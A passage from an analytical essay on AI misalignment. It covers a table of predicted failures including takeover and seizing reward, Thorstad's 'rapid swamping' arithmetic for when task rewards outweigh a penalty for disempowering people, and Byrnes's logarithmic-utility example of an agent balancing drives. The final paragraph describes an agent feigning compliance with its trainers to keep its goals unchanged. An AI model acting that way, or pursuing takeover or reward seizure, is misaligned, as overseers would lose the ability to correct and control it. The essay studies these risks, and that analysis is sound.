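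| It protects its present goals | Its drives concern future results, and changing them would make those results less likely |
| It takes over from people | One drive keeps gaining from more power, and the drives against harming people are weak |
| It seizes control of its reward | It has a drive for reward and plans far ahead |
| Training on a poor proxy makes it behave worse | Training is strong enough to find behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted |

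The last prediction doesn't require the agent to have a goal, because the training, rather than the agent, maximises the proxy. An agent with nothing more than a bundle of habits could acquire the habit of teaching to the test.

Takeover is the prediction that depends most on how an agent's drives combine. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of value from each completed task and loses 1,000 if it disempowers people. If taking over would let it complete 10,000 more tasks, the gain outweighs the loss. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping". If the value of completed tasks levels off at 500, no number of tasks can outweigh the loss. A drive against disempowering people therefore gives reliable protection only if the value of completing tasks has a limit or the penalty for disempowerment grows with the stakes.

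Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would be this badly misaligned, because language models understand human values well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave good moral reasons. This is reasonable evidence that models can recognise a terrible plan, but weaker evidence about what they would do during a long task. During its cybersecurity test, for example, Claude Mythos 5 discounted warning signs that it could recognise in isolation.

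Reflection might turn a bundle of drives into one objective. An agent that wants both proofs and paintings could get more proofs by removing its desire to paint. Byrnes thinks it more likely that such an agent would keep both desires and divide its time. He gives the example of an agent whose utility is the sum of two logarithms. If it has ten hours and produces one proof or one painting per hour, its utility is

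U = ln(proofs) + ln(paintings)

Five proofs and five paintings give a utility of 3.2, while nine proofs and one painting give 2.2. As the number of paintings approaches zero, the utility falls without limit, so the agent, judging by its current utility function, would never remove its desire to paint. The agent has a single utility function, though an observer would see two lasting interests. If its utility were a plain sum, with each proof worth slightly more than a painting, it would spend all ten hours on proofs.

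A less orderly bundle of drives might have no fixed exchange rate between them, like the maze network that was drawn to cheese when the cheese was nearby. An agent with such drives might notice on reflection that it wastes effort going back and forth, and settle on a rate. Many different rates would end the waste, so the one it chose could depend on which drive was strongest when it reflected. Reflection could also move an agent with something like approval reward towards whatever it admired, which might be a person with many interests.

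Further training could have a similar effect. If developers reward agents for finishing long projects, drives that interrupt one another will reduce that reward, so training should favour some way of settling conflicts between them. But that method only has to work on the projects used in training, and the agents that learned to find a second type of object kept some of their interest in the first. An agent that understood its training might also resist such changes. If it wanted to keep its present goals, it would have a reason to behave as its trainers wished, so that training would not change those goals.
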